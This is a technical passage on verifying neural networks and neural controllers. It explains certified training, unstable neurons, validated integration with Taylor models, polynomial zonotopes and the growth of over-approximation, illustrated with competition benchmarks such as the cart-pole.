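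Xiao and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, adding a penalty for unstable neurons, those whose limits lay on both sides of zero. With a strong penalty, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without it, and verification was 65 times faster. Accuracy fell by one percentage point. Weaker penalties lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

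The penalty changes the weights as well as the number of unstable neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that stability caused the whole speed-up. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) describes the same problem in training experiments, calling it impossible to change only the number of unstable neurons and hold everything else fixed.

A VNN-COMP benchmark called Relusplitter comes closer to isolating the effect. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but every output stays the same. One way to do this is to take a neuron whose output z always lies between 1 and 3 and replace it with

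2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

This expression always equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Relusplitter uses such rewriting to make easy queries difficult, and it allows three times as long for the rewritten versions. The extra difficulty can't come from the property or the function the network computes, because neither has changed.

A loose bound can also be enough to answer an open-loop query. If the true minimum of F is 5 and the tool can only show that F is above 0.1, the proof is just as valid. The tool can tune every slope for this one condition, and no later calculation starts from the loose bound.

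### Training networks to be verifiable

Many of the networks that verifiers handle well were trained with methods designed to make proofs easier. Ordinary training reduces a network's error on a set of examples. Adversarial training reduces its error on altered examples that an attack such as PGD has found. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the error over all allowed changes, usually calculated at least partly with IBP, so it favours weights that give tight bounds.

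As a side effect, IBP training tends to make many neurons permanently inactive. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) explains that this happens because such neurons have the tightest interval bounds. Too many inactive neurons reduce what the network can learn.

Mao and colleagues compared training methods on one convolutional architecture, CNN7. The table shows their results for PGD training and MTL-IBP, a certified method that combines the PGD and IBP errors. All figures are percentages of test images, and ε is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

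| Images | ε | Training | Correct without changes | Withstood attacks | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | PGD | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
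| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | PGD | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the PGD-trained network withstood attacks on more images than the MTL-IBP network. It may well be more robust, but the verifier could prove robustness on almost none of the images. With certified training (MTL-IBP), the verifier could prove robustness on 64% of the images, but ordinary accuracy was about ten percentage points lower.

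Each "about 0" entry rests on only ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A verifier that could prove 20% of images in general would still fail on all ten about one time in nine. However, Mao and colleagues tested this method and a second adversarial method, EDAC, in five settings each, and the verifier failed in all 100 attempts. Their verifier was MN-BaB, which also combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound, so a different tool might do somewhat better.

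The certified networks also have fewer unstable neurons. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many as EDAC. Mao and colleagues estimated these numbers by applying 50 random changes to each image and counting the neurons that switched on or off. Both adversarial and certified training left far fewer unstable neurons than standard training, so a network with standard training is probably harder to verify than one trained by either method.

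Several VNN-COMP benchmarks use networks of this kind. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds, the six robust classifiers in Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark with MTL-IBP, and one of the two vision transformers with a small IBP term. High scores on these benchmarks reflect real proofs about large networks, but they don't show that the tools would do as well on an arbitrary classifier of the same size.

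### Queries that remain out of reach

Each split can double the number of cases, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. That is about a million cases for 20 neurons and about 10³⁰ for 100. With better bounds, a verifier can usually avoid checking most of them, but no known method does so for every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the early verifier Reluplex, proved that the problem is NP-complete.

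A VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU illustrates why the problem is so hard. Its designer, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, converted logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check this clause:

ReLU(b − a − c).

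A ReLU neuron can check one clause of a Boolean satisfiability puzzle by outputting 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Other neurons can check that every input is 0 or 1. Asking whether any set of input values passes all the checks is then an ordinary verification query. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

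Queries can also be difficult when nobody designed them to be. When Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for ε = 2/255, 6.6% of queries timed out on the network with narrower layers and 14.3% on the wider one. For two similar networks trained for ε = 8/255, the rate was 1.3% at both widths. This may be because training for a larger ε produces networks whose interval bounds lie much closer to the exact ones, as Mao and colleagues measured. But the pair trained for the larger ε is less accurate, at about 57% on unaltered images compared with about 84% for the other pair.

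Without such strong pressure from training, wider input sets make verification harder. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that adversarially trained networks become less verifiable as ε grows. The effect was large in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which were checked with a 2018 verifier and a 120-second limit. At ε = 2/255, their baseline network withstood PGD attacks on 51.6% of images, and the verifier proved robustness for 45.5%. At ε = 8/255, a network trained for that value withstood attacks on 31.3%, but the verifier proved robustness for only 7.1%. Adding the stability penalty raised the proved share to 20.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%.

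## What the plant model adds to the calculation

Bound propagation works on a network because a network is a finite list of operations, and a verifier can enclose each one between two lines. A plant model is a differential equation, x′ = f(x, u), which gives only the rate at which the state changes. For most nonlinear plants, no exact formula gives the state at a later time, so a closed-loop verifier has to enclose the solutions without one, and repeat this in every control step.

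Suppose the navigation robot's state at some reading lies in a set X. For each state x in X, the robot holds the action π(x) for 0.2 seconds. The verifier needs a set that contains the robot's state at every moment of those 0.2 seconds, for every x in X. Checking the state only at the readings is not enough, because the robot could cut across a corner of the obstacle between readings.

### One step of validated integration

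Validated integration solves a differential equation numerically with a guaranteed bound on the error. The robot's first control step can be worked through by hand. The coordinates p and q start between 2.9 and 3.1, the heading θ and speed v start at zero, and the controller's last layer keeps both actions, u₁ and u₂, between −1 and 1.

1. Guess a box that might contain every state during the step. Here, let θ and v lie between −0.2 and 0.2, p between 2.86 and 3.14, and q between 2.89 and 3.11.
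2. Check the guess. Inside the box, θ and v change at a rate of at most 1, p at a rate of at most 0.2, and q at a rate of at most 0.04. Over 0.2 seconds, θ and v can therefore change by 0.2, p by 0.04 and q by 0.008. None of them can leave the box, so the guess holds. If it had failed, the tool would have tried a larger box or a shorter step.
3. Expand the solution as a polynomial in time. The robot starts at rest with acceleration u₂, so the first terms for p are p(0) + u₂t²/2.
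4. Bound what the polynomial leaves out. By Taylor's theorem, this is t³/6 times the third derivative of p at some moment during the step. That derivative is −2u₁u₂ sin θ − vu₁² cos θ, which is at most 0.6 in size anywhere in the box. The error is therefore at most 0.6 × 0.2³/6 = 0.0008.

The result is

p(t) = p(0) + u₂t²/2 + e, with e between −0.0008 and 0.0008.

This is a Taylor model, which *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) defines as a polynomial plus an interval. It holds at every moment of the step, so the tool can use it to check for collisions that happen between readings. It is also much tighter than the box it came from, letting p change by at most 0.0208 instead of 0.04. The polynomial also records which end position belongs to which start and action.

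The interval is still wider than necessary. Solving this simple case exactly shows that the true error never exceeds 0.0002. A tool can reduce the excess by adding terms to the polynomial or by dividing the control step into several shorter integration steps, but both take more time.

In later control steps, the heading and speed also vary across the set, so the tool must expand cos θ and sin θ as polynomials in the state. A Taylor expansion is most accurate near the centre of the set and can be very inaccurate on a wide one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x from −1 to 1. A Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times wider than the true range, and raising the degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole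 interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times too wide.

Sines and cosines do not cause such a breakdown, because their Taylor series converge everywhere. Xie and Alanwar expect only a constant-factor gain from the switch for these functions. Nearly all current tools use Taylor expansions, including every tool entered in the ARCH competition's category for nonlinear plants in the past five years.

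### The cost of state dimension

A polynomial of degree k in n variables can have up to

C(n + k, k) = (n + k)! / (n! k!)

terms. The count rises steeply with the number of state variables:

| Plant | State variables | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation robot | 4 | 5 | 35 | 126 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 7 | 84 | 462 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 13 | 455 | 6,188 |

The tool needs one such polynomial for each state variable. At degree 3, that makes 140 coefficients for the robot and 5,460 for the quadrotor. Multiplying two full polynomials pairs every term of one with every term of the other, which takes 1,225 products for the robot and about 207,000 for the quadrotor. If the tool also treats the quadrotor's three held actions as variables, each degree-3 polynomial has 816 terms instead of 455.

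Developers avoid much of this computation by keeping the degree low. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach used degree 1 in the state and degree 3 or 5 in time on every benchmark that has a differential equation. A quadrotor polynomial then needs only 13 terms in the state for each power of time. But the error interval has to cover all the curvature that the linear terms miss, which may be one reason JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove the quadrotor's specification.

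The attitude-control and quadrotor benchmarks give some idea of how the number of state variables affects verification time. The two controllers are almost the same size and have the same control step, but the quadrotor has twice as many state variables. CROWN-Reach proved the attitude-control specification in 3.2 seconds, compared with 58 minutes for the quadrotor. CORA took 5.2 seconds, compared with 33 seconds. But the benchmarks differ in more than dimension. The quadrotor's starting ranges are 80 times as wide, and its horizon is 50 control steps instead of 30. CROWN-Reach also had to divide the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 boxes.

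CORA failed on the airplane and on attitude control when Akinwande and colleagues tested it with a simplified plant. They attribute the failures to dimension and network size. That explanation is doubtful for attitude control, because CORA proved the original version in about five seconds and also handled the larger quadrotor.

The calculation is quick for VerticalCAS, which has no differential equation. Its state changes once a second by a fixed formula, so the tools do not have to enclose the states between readings. No tool took more than 0.4 seconds on any proof, although the short horizon of ten steps also helps.

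### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA stores its sets as polynomial zonotopes. In an ordinary zonotope, each generator has its own factor. In a polynomial zonotope, generators can share factors, and the factors can appear as powers and products. For example, the points

α(1, 0) + α²(0, 1), with α from −1 to 1,

form a parabola that runs from (−1, 1) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). No ordinary zonotope can follow this curve, because zonotopes don't bend. The smallest box around it has an area of 2, while the curve itself has none.

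A polynomial zonotope can also represent errors, using ordinary generators with factors of their own. Kochdumper and Althoff show that any Taylor model converts into this form without loss. Its polynomial becomes the generators with shared factors, and its error interval becomes the ordinary ones. An earlier format stored a generator for every possible combination of factors, or 30,045,015 generators for 20 factors at degree 10. Kochdumper and Althoff introduced a sparse format that stores only the combinations in use.

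Even so, the representation grows at every step. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) describes the basic procedure for ordinary zonotopes. The tool replaces the plant's equations with a linear approximation, applies it to the current set, and adds another set to cover the approximation error. Adding two zonotopes joins their lists of generators. If the robot's plant adds four error generators per control step, it adds 120 over the horizon, not counting any from the controller. Since every later operation processes the whole list, the tool must repeatedly replace the set with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators.

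One way to do this is to enclose the surplus generators in a box. For example, the box around the set generated by (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1) needs only two generators, (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), but it has 3.2 times the area of the original set because it loses the link between the two coordinates. Another way is to stretch some of the remaining generators until they cover the surplus. This preserves more of the set's direction but can also make it larger.

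RAZeR chooses between the two methods for each generator by predicting which will cause less growth in the next step. Krsmanović and colleagues tested it on eleven nonlinear scenarios. It gave tighter sets than the best single method in almost all of them and took 10% longer on average. In some runs, a single fixed method failed because the set grew out of control. Reduction is therefore one source of the error that builds up over many steps.

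### One representation for the network and the plant

CORA also uses polynomial zonotopes for the controller. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, it replaces each neuron's activation function with a quadratic polynomial over the range of inputs the neuron can receive, then adds an interval to cover the approximation error. A ReLU needs this approximation only if it is unstable. The output set of actions shares factors with the input set of states, so CORA can still track which action belongs to which state when it moves on to the plant.

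This method becomes computationally demanding for deep networks because each layer of quadratic approximations can double the polynomial's degree. The degree can reach 4 after two hidden layers and 32 after five. With four factors, the polynomial can then have up to 70 terms after two layers and 58,905 after five. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the set after each layer of a deep network, or using linear approximations instead. CROWN avoids this growth because its final bound has one coefficient per network input, regardless of the number of layers.

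Two other tools of this type differ in how they turn the network into polynomials. ReachNN fits a single Bernstein polynomial to the whole controller, using the network's outputs at points on a grid. The size of this polynomial hardly depends on the network's depth, but it grows with the number of inputs. For n inputs, a polynomial of degree 3 in each input needs 4ⁿ grid points, which is 256 for four inputs and about 16.8 million for twelve.

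*POLAR* (2021) presents a tool of the same name that passes Taylor models through the layers. It works neuron by neuron, so it needs only polynomials in one variable. A ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, where its slope jumps, so POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial there. To slow the growth of error terms, it keeps some of them in symbolic form instead of merging them into an interval at every layer.

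### Separate tools for the network and the plant

CROWN-Reach analyzes the controller with open-loop verification methods. CROWN or α-CROWN bounds each action above and below by linear functions of the state, and the Flow\* library encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models. The controller analysis can then handle the same large networks as α,β-CROWN, but the tool has to translate between linear bounds and Taylor models at every control step.

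How much the translation preserves can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, the next state is x − u, and the network verifier has shown that

0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ 0.5x + 0.1.

The Taylor model gives the action as u = 0.5x + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1. The next state, x − u, is then 0.5x − e. For x between −1 and 1, this lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the controller is steering the state towards zero. If the tool passes on only the range of u, −0.6 to 0.6, the next state could be anywhere from −1.6 to 1.6. The set of possible states then appears to grow, even though the bounds on the network's output are the same.

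CROWN-Reach avoids most of this loss by combining the linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically. It cannot preserve any curved relationship between state and action, so the curvature has to go into the error interval. If the lower and upper bounds have different slopes, the interval also has to cover the widest gap between them.

JuliaReach analyses the network with ordinary zonotopes and the plant with Taylor models. At a fixed time, a Taylor model of degree 1 in the state is a zonotope, so converting it for the network loses nothing. Converting the network's output back is harder, because a Taylor model of degree 1 in n variables can hold only n free generators and a box, while the network can add a generator for every unstable neuron. JuliaReach therefore has to reduce the output zonotope before converting it.

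Other teams have combined tools in similar ways. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, describe NNV, which analyses the network with star sets (zonotope-like sets with extra linear constraints on the factors) and can use CORA for a nonlinear plant. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, describe both the network and the plant with expressions in the same symbols, which preserves linear dependencies between them.

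Immrax mostly avoids polynomials. Its simpler method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each state variable and derives a new differential equation for these limits. The robot's four variables become eight, and a single trajectory of the new system gives a box around all the robot's possible states at each moment. Because the number of variables only doubles, high-dimensional plants need relatively little computation, but a box doesn't capture how the variables depend on each other. A newer method in immrax uses polytopes, which are sets with flat faces that can point in any direction, and uses CROWN to compute lower and upper bounds with the same slope.

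Neither design was consistently better in the competition. CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but only CROWN-Reach succeeded on the first double pendulum. The benchmarks also barely test CROWN-Reach's main strength, because all the controllers are small.

### GPUs and CPUs

In CROWN-Reach, a GPU can speed up only the network bounds in each control step, because the Taylor models run on several CPU threads. Immrax is written in JAX, a numerical computing library that can run the entire calculation on a GPU. Sasaki and colleagues mention no GPU support for CORA, written in MATLAB, or JuliaReach, written in Julia. The competition's server has a 64-core processor and no listed GPU, so the published times probably reflect CPUs alone.

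The network is often easier to bound than the plant, so adding a GPU might not have changed the results much. Akinwande and colleagues put the network and plant into one computation graph and found that most of the error that mattered for their bounds came from the plant. On the unicycle benchmark, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the initial pass.

### Simplified plants and continuous feedback

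The easiest way to avoid validated integration is to replace the differential equation with a formula. Euler's method assumes that the rate of change stays constant throughout a step of length δ:

x(t + δ) = x(t) + δ f(x(t), u).

The plant is now a finite list of operations, like a network, and the tool no longer has to enclose anything between readings. To run CROWN-Reach on such a plant, Akinwande and colleagues removed the code for the guessed box and the bound on the integration error.

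But the formula describes an Euler approximation of the system, which can behave differently from the original differential equations. If the robot accelerates at full power in a straight line from rest, it travels 0.5 units in the first second, but only 0.4 under Euler's method with steps of 0.2 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues list the single pendulum and two TORA controllers among the systems whose specifications fail in the Euler version. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved all three specifications for the original equations.

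Xie and Alanwar use the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate than Euler's method. Its error in a single step is proportional to the fifth power of the step length, so halving the step makes the error about 32 times smaller, compared with four times for Euler's method. Xie and Alanwar state that their proofs apply to the Runge–Kutta formula. Extending the proofs to the differential equation would require a bound on the difference between the formula's result and the equation's solution at each reading, and a set that contains the motion between readings.

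Immrax keeps the differential equation but makes the feedback continuous, which turns the loop into a single equation, x′ = f(x, π(x)), with no held action to track. This change reverses the verification result for the single pendulum. The violating trajectory starts at the upper corner of the initial set, with an angle of 1.175 and an angular velocity of 0.2, and does not reach the required range of 0 to 1 within 0.5 seconds.

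The change may also affect attitude control, but the competition report is inconsistent about immrax's result: the table lists a violation, while the text describes a proof. Either way, neither Euler's method nor continuous feedback over-approximates the original system, so a proof for the simplified version would not carry over to a controller that holds its actions.

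## How over-approximation grows from one time step to the next

At the end of each control step, a closed-loop verifier has an over-approximation of the reachable set, which can include states the system can't reach. The verifier can't separate these from the reachable states, so it has to start the next step from the whole set. The excess therefore carries into the next step's calculation, where it can grow.

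How fast the over-approximation grows depends largely on which relationships the tool discards between steps. Made-up systems with one or two variables show this well because their true behaviour is easy to work out by hand.

### The dependency problem in a loop

Consider a plant with a single state variable, whose next value is

x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The controller sets u = −0.7x, so the closed loop gives x⁺ = 0.5x, and x halves at every step.

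Suppose x starts anywhere between −r and r, and the verifier passes only the range of the action, −0.7r to 0.7r, to the plant. Adding this to the range of 1.2x gives a next state between −1.9r and 1.9r. After 10 such steps, the verifier's set has a radius of about 613r, while the true set has shrunk to a radius of about 0.001r.

A better open-loop verifier would not help, because the range of u in the first step is already exact. The error comes from allowing x = r together with u = 0.7r, although the controller outputs u = −0.7r when x = r. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, explain that this approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary. The computed range of x grows even faster than it would with no controller, when it would grow only 6.2-fold in 10 steps.

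When two dependent terms largely cancel, interval arithmetic still adds their widths. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, calls this kind of dependency "cancellation". It is common in feedback control because a stabilising controller works by cancelling part of the plant's own motion.

A tool can succeed without knowing the exact relationship. Suppose it has shown only that u lies within (0.7 − s)r of −sx, for some slope s between 0 and 0.7. The new radius is then

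(1.2 − s)r + (0.7 − s)r = (1.9 − 2s)r.

The computed set grows by 30% per step when s = 0.3 and shrinks by 30% per step when s = 0.6. It stays the same size at s = 0.45, so the tool needs to capture a little under two thirds of the controller's true slope to stop the set from growing.

Most closed-loop tools preserve some relationship of this kind within each control step. For example, the method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between CROWN bounds on the controller and validated integration of the plant, and expresses both in the same Taylor models. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, methods that combine functions in this way often become too slow when the plant has many state variables. Their own method tracks only first-order interactions between the network and the plant, and they tested it on a line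 of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

Passing only ranges from one step to the next is sometimes enough. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax proved the adaptive cruise control specification in 0.12 seconds with a simple method that substitutes bounds on the network's output into bounds on the plant. The cars in that benchmark start at least 79 units apart, and the safety rule never requires a gap of more than 52.3, so the proof can succeed even with a lot of over-approximation.

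### The wrapping effect

A computed set can also grow when there is no controller. Imagine a system with two variables that turns its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step:

x⁺ = 0.71x + 0.71y, y⁺ = −0.71x + 0.71y.

Suppose each time step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees without changing its size. A tool that stores only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a larger upright square, whose sides are √2 ≈ 1.41 times as long. The next step rotates this larger square, and the tool must enclose it again. After 10 steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area.

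This is called the wrapping effect. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) traces its discovery to Ramon Moore in 1965. Moore founded interval analysis, the study of calculations with guaranteed lower and upper limits. His standard example of the effect was a differential equation that only rotates the plane.

Shorter steps can make wrapping worse. Neumaier gives the growth factor for the box's width in a turn of α as cos α + sin α, for angles up to 90 degrees. Turning the box through a full circle in eight turns of 45 degrees makes it 16 times as wide, while 360 turns of one degree make it about 480 times as wide. The integration error in a plant model, by contrast, falls as the steps get shorter.

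Both examples so far arise because a tool that calculates with boxes multiplies each width by the absolute value of its coefficient. The coefficients 1.2 and −0.7 contribute 1.9 instead of 0.5, and 0.71 and −0.71 contribute 1.41. Neumaier therefore treats wrapping as a special form of the dependency problem, in which the quantities that vary together are the coordinates of the set.

The computed box can grow even when the system is stable. If the system above also shrank all distances by 20% at each step, the width of the box would still grow by a factor of 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 per step. After 50 steps, the true set would be about 0.00001 times its original width, while the computed box would be about 480 times its original width.

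In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured this kind of growth in a loop with a neural controller. Their simulated rover drives at constant speed and steers with a ReLU network that has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. They used two methods to calculate all starting states from which the rover might hit an obstacle within a given time, allowing for errors in its sensors. The first used the tool NNV and enclosed the set in a box at every step. The second, RoVer-CoRe, works on a grid of a million states and so does not force the set into a fixed shape.

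| Time horizon (seconds) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume with NNV | 50.9 | 94.9 | 162.2 | 260.9 | 365.3 |
| Volume with RoVer-CoRe | 27.4 | 39.9 | 58.1 | 82.8 | 115.3 |
| Ratio | 1.86 | 2.38 | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.17 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect. The experiment can't fully isolate this effect, because the two methods also bound the network differently. RoVer-CoRe's sets are not exact either, so the ratios may understate NNV's true excess. The grid is practical here because the rover has only three state variables. At the same resolution, a grid for the competition's quadrotor, which has 12, would have 10²⁴ points.

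### Shapes that move with the set

Interval analysts developed several remedies for wrapping long before anyone verified neural controllers. The simplest is to let the box rotate and shear with the motion, so that it becomes a parallelepiped. A linear system maps one parallelepiped exactly onto another, so the tool only has to enclose the small new error from each step.

The method fails when the system stretches the set much more in one direction than in another. The parallelepiped then becomes long and thin, and even a small error forces a large extension at its sharp corners. Neher and colleagues call such breakdowns "a rule rather than an exception". Rudolf Lohner solved much of this problem by enclosing the set in a rectangular box, rotated to line up with the set's longest edge.

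Neither shape can follow a set that bends, but Taylor models can, because they describe the set as a polynomial in the starting state. However, the error interval attached to the polynomial is an axis-aligned box, and basic Taylor-model methods carry it forward with ordinary interval arithmetic. Neumaier concludes that Taylor models can greatly reduce the wrapping caused by nonlinearity, but not the wrapping in the error term.

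Neher and colleagues work through an example with the plant u′ = v, v′ = u². Each variable starts in a range of width 0.1. After one integration step, the error interval for u is 0.00013 wide, and after two it is 0.00028 wide. The polynomials also grow from seven terms in total to ten. The interval is still tiny, but Neher and colleagues warn that such intervals often grow exponentially until the method breaks down.

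A technique called shrink wrapping removes the interval by enlarging the polynomial part until it covers the error. In one example, the polynomial part has to grow by 11%. The new set is slightly too large, but it has no separate interval to wrap in the next step. Shrink wrapping resembles the parallelepiped method and fails under similar conditions.

Better shapes take more computation. Neumaier reports that Kyoko Makino used both Lohner's program and a Taylor-model program to enclose an asteroid's orbit. The Taylor-model program produced about a thousandth of the excess per revolution but took about 60 times as long.

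### Links from the first step to the last

A tool can also avoid boxes by expressing every later state in terms of the initial one. In the rotating example, it would store each state as a combination of x₀ and y₀. After eight turns of 45 degrees, the state would again be exactly x₀ and y₀, so the computed set would have its original size.

Akinwande and colleagues built both approaches into their tool, CLIPPER. Its "concrete" mode makes a new box at every time step, much as interval bound propagation does at every layer. This takes two bounds per state variable at each step, or 240 bounds over the navigation robot's 30 steps. The "symbolic" mode carries linear bounds back through the steps to the initial state, which preserves the links between coordinates and between times. CLIPPER uses the concrete mode by default and the symbolic mode where a check fails.

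Symbolic bounds take more computation because each one has to pass through all the earlier steps. For the robot's 30 steps, bounding every state this way takes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 single-step passes, compared with 30 if each calculation starts from the latest box. For 500 steps, it takes 125,250. A tool that tracks approximation errors symbolically also adds new symbols at each step, just as a zonotope gains generators. At four per step, it would have 2,000 after 500 steps. Merging old symbols into a box keeps the expression short but brings back the wrapping.

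*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the expressions can become. Its controllers choose each action by gradient descent, a repeated adjustment that lowers a predicted cost, rather than with a neural network. In the cart-pole example, the controller makes eight adjustments per action, or 400 over 50 control steps. Written out in full, the formula for one part of the gradient has 31,158 terms in its numerator and 486 in its denominator. Le and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by handling the physical state and the planned actions as two smaller problems, with shrink wrapping between them. They also carry some error terms forward symbolically.

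Even symbolic bounds depend on boxes. To enclose a sine or an unstable neuron at step 20 between two lines, a tool first needs the range of the input to that sine or neuron. CLIPPER gets these ranges from a preliminary run in concrete mode. If wrapping has made the ranges too wide, the lines are too far apart, and the final bound is loose even though it preserves every link. Unrolling a loop into one computation graph therefore doesn't remove the growth, even if the graph is small, because each later copy of the controller uses ranges computed from the copies before it.

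Akinwande and colleagues also store the final set at each step as a box, and they think this probably explains why CORA was faster on the unicycle and the navigation robot. In both systems, the set rotates as the vehicle turns. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. On the two navigation controllers, CLIPPER took 865 and 106 seconds, and CORA took 265 and 7.

### Errors that grow with the set

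Suppose a tool keeps every linear link, so its only error comes from replacing curves with straight lines. If the true loop halves the radius at every step and the tool adds a fixed error e, then

r⁺ = 0.5r + e.

If each step halves the radius r and then adds an error e, the radius settles at r = 2e, the solution of r = 0.5r + e. An error of 0.01 per step therefore adds up to no more than 0.02, however many steps follow. In general, if each step multiplies the radius by a factor a below 1 before adding e, the radius settles at e/(1 − a).

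The error is rarely fixed, though, because a straight line fits a curve worse over a wider range. Replacing cos θ with 1, for example, gives an error of about 0.005 at θ = 0.1 but 0.02 at θ = 0.2. Doubling the width makes the error four times as large. If the error equals r², the recursion becomes

r⁺ = 0.5r + r².

Two starting radii that are fairly close together then lead to opposite results:

| Step | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
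|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.74 |

The radius shrinks if 0.5r + r² is less than r, which means r must be below 0.5. For a general contraction factor a and an error of cr², the condition is ar + cr² < r, or

r < (1 − a)/c.

Below this threshold, the system's contraction narrows the set more than the approximation error widens it. Above it, the error widens the set, which makes the next error larger.

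The computed set can therefore explode even when the system is stable. If the r² term is entirely approximation error, the true set that starts at 0.6 shrinks to 0.02 in five steps, while the computed one grows to 2.74. Once the computed set includes states far from any true trajectory, the tool has to follow those too, and the controller may not stabilise the system from there.

If a ReLU neuron switches exactly at the centre of the set, its approximation error is proportional to the set's size r, so halving r only halves the error. If it switches anywhere else, the error is zero once the set is too small to reach the switching point.

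### Why a smaller initial set can rescue a proof

An initial radius of 0.3 instead of 0.6 is well below the example's threshold, and the radius falls to 0.24 in the first step. The proof now succeeds with the same controller and plant. Verifiers can therefore split the initial set into smaller pieces and check each one separately.

Neumaier cites a general result of this type by P. Eijgenraam. Under natural conditions and with exact arithmetic, an algorithm similar to Lohner's can enclose the trajectories from a starting set for any length of time, if the set is small enough. How small it must be depends on the length of time, and it can be tiny.

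Fixed errors limit how much a smaller set can help. Adding an error of 0.05 per step to the example gives

r⁺ = 0.5r + r² + 0.05.

The threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.36, so the computed set now grows without bound from a starting radius of 0.4. Below the threshold, the radius settles at 0.14 instead of shrinking to zero. If the fixed error is greater than 0.0625, the set grows without bound from any starting radius. The tool then has to be more precise, for example by taking shorter integration steps.

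Higher-degree polynomials can raise the threshold, but they have more terms. If the error were r⁴ instead of r², the set would shrink from any radius below 0.79.

These recursions describe one variable with the same contraction at every step. Real plants have several variables, and a set may widen before it shrinks, so no single threshold applies to a whole benchmark. Still, the two specifications left undecided in the 2026 closed-loop competition show some of the same behaviour.

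### The cart-pole

The cart-pole controller chooses a new action every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers 10 seconds, so there are 500 control steps, ten times as many as in any other benchmark in the competition. From 8 seconds onwards, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The position and the angle start anywhere within 0.1 of zero, so their ranges have to shrink a hundredfold in 400 steps.

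Spread evenly, this reduction is only 1.1% per step, and a tool that adds 1% excess at each step would cancel nearly all of it. An extra 1% per step multiplies a width by 145 over 500 steps, but by only 1.35 over the navigation robot's 30 steps. A fixed error e added at each step also builds up more when the contraction is slow. At 1.1% per step, the accumulated error settles at about 87e, so e would have to stay below roughly 0.00001 to meet the specification. The real controller may contract faster, which would leave more room for error.

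Sasaki and colleagues' explanation, frequent control steps, is plausible because some errors arise once per step regardless of its length, such as those from simplifying the set or converting it between representations. Curvature probably matters less, because the state moves very little in 0.02 seconds and the pole starts close to upright, where sine is nearly linear and cosine is nearly constant.

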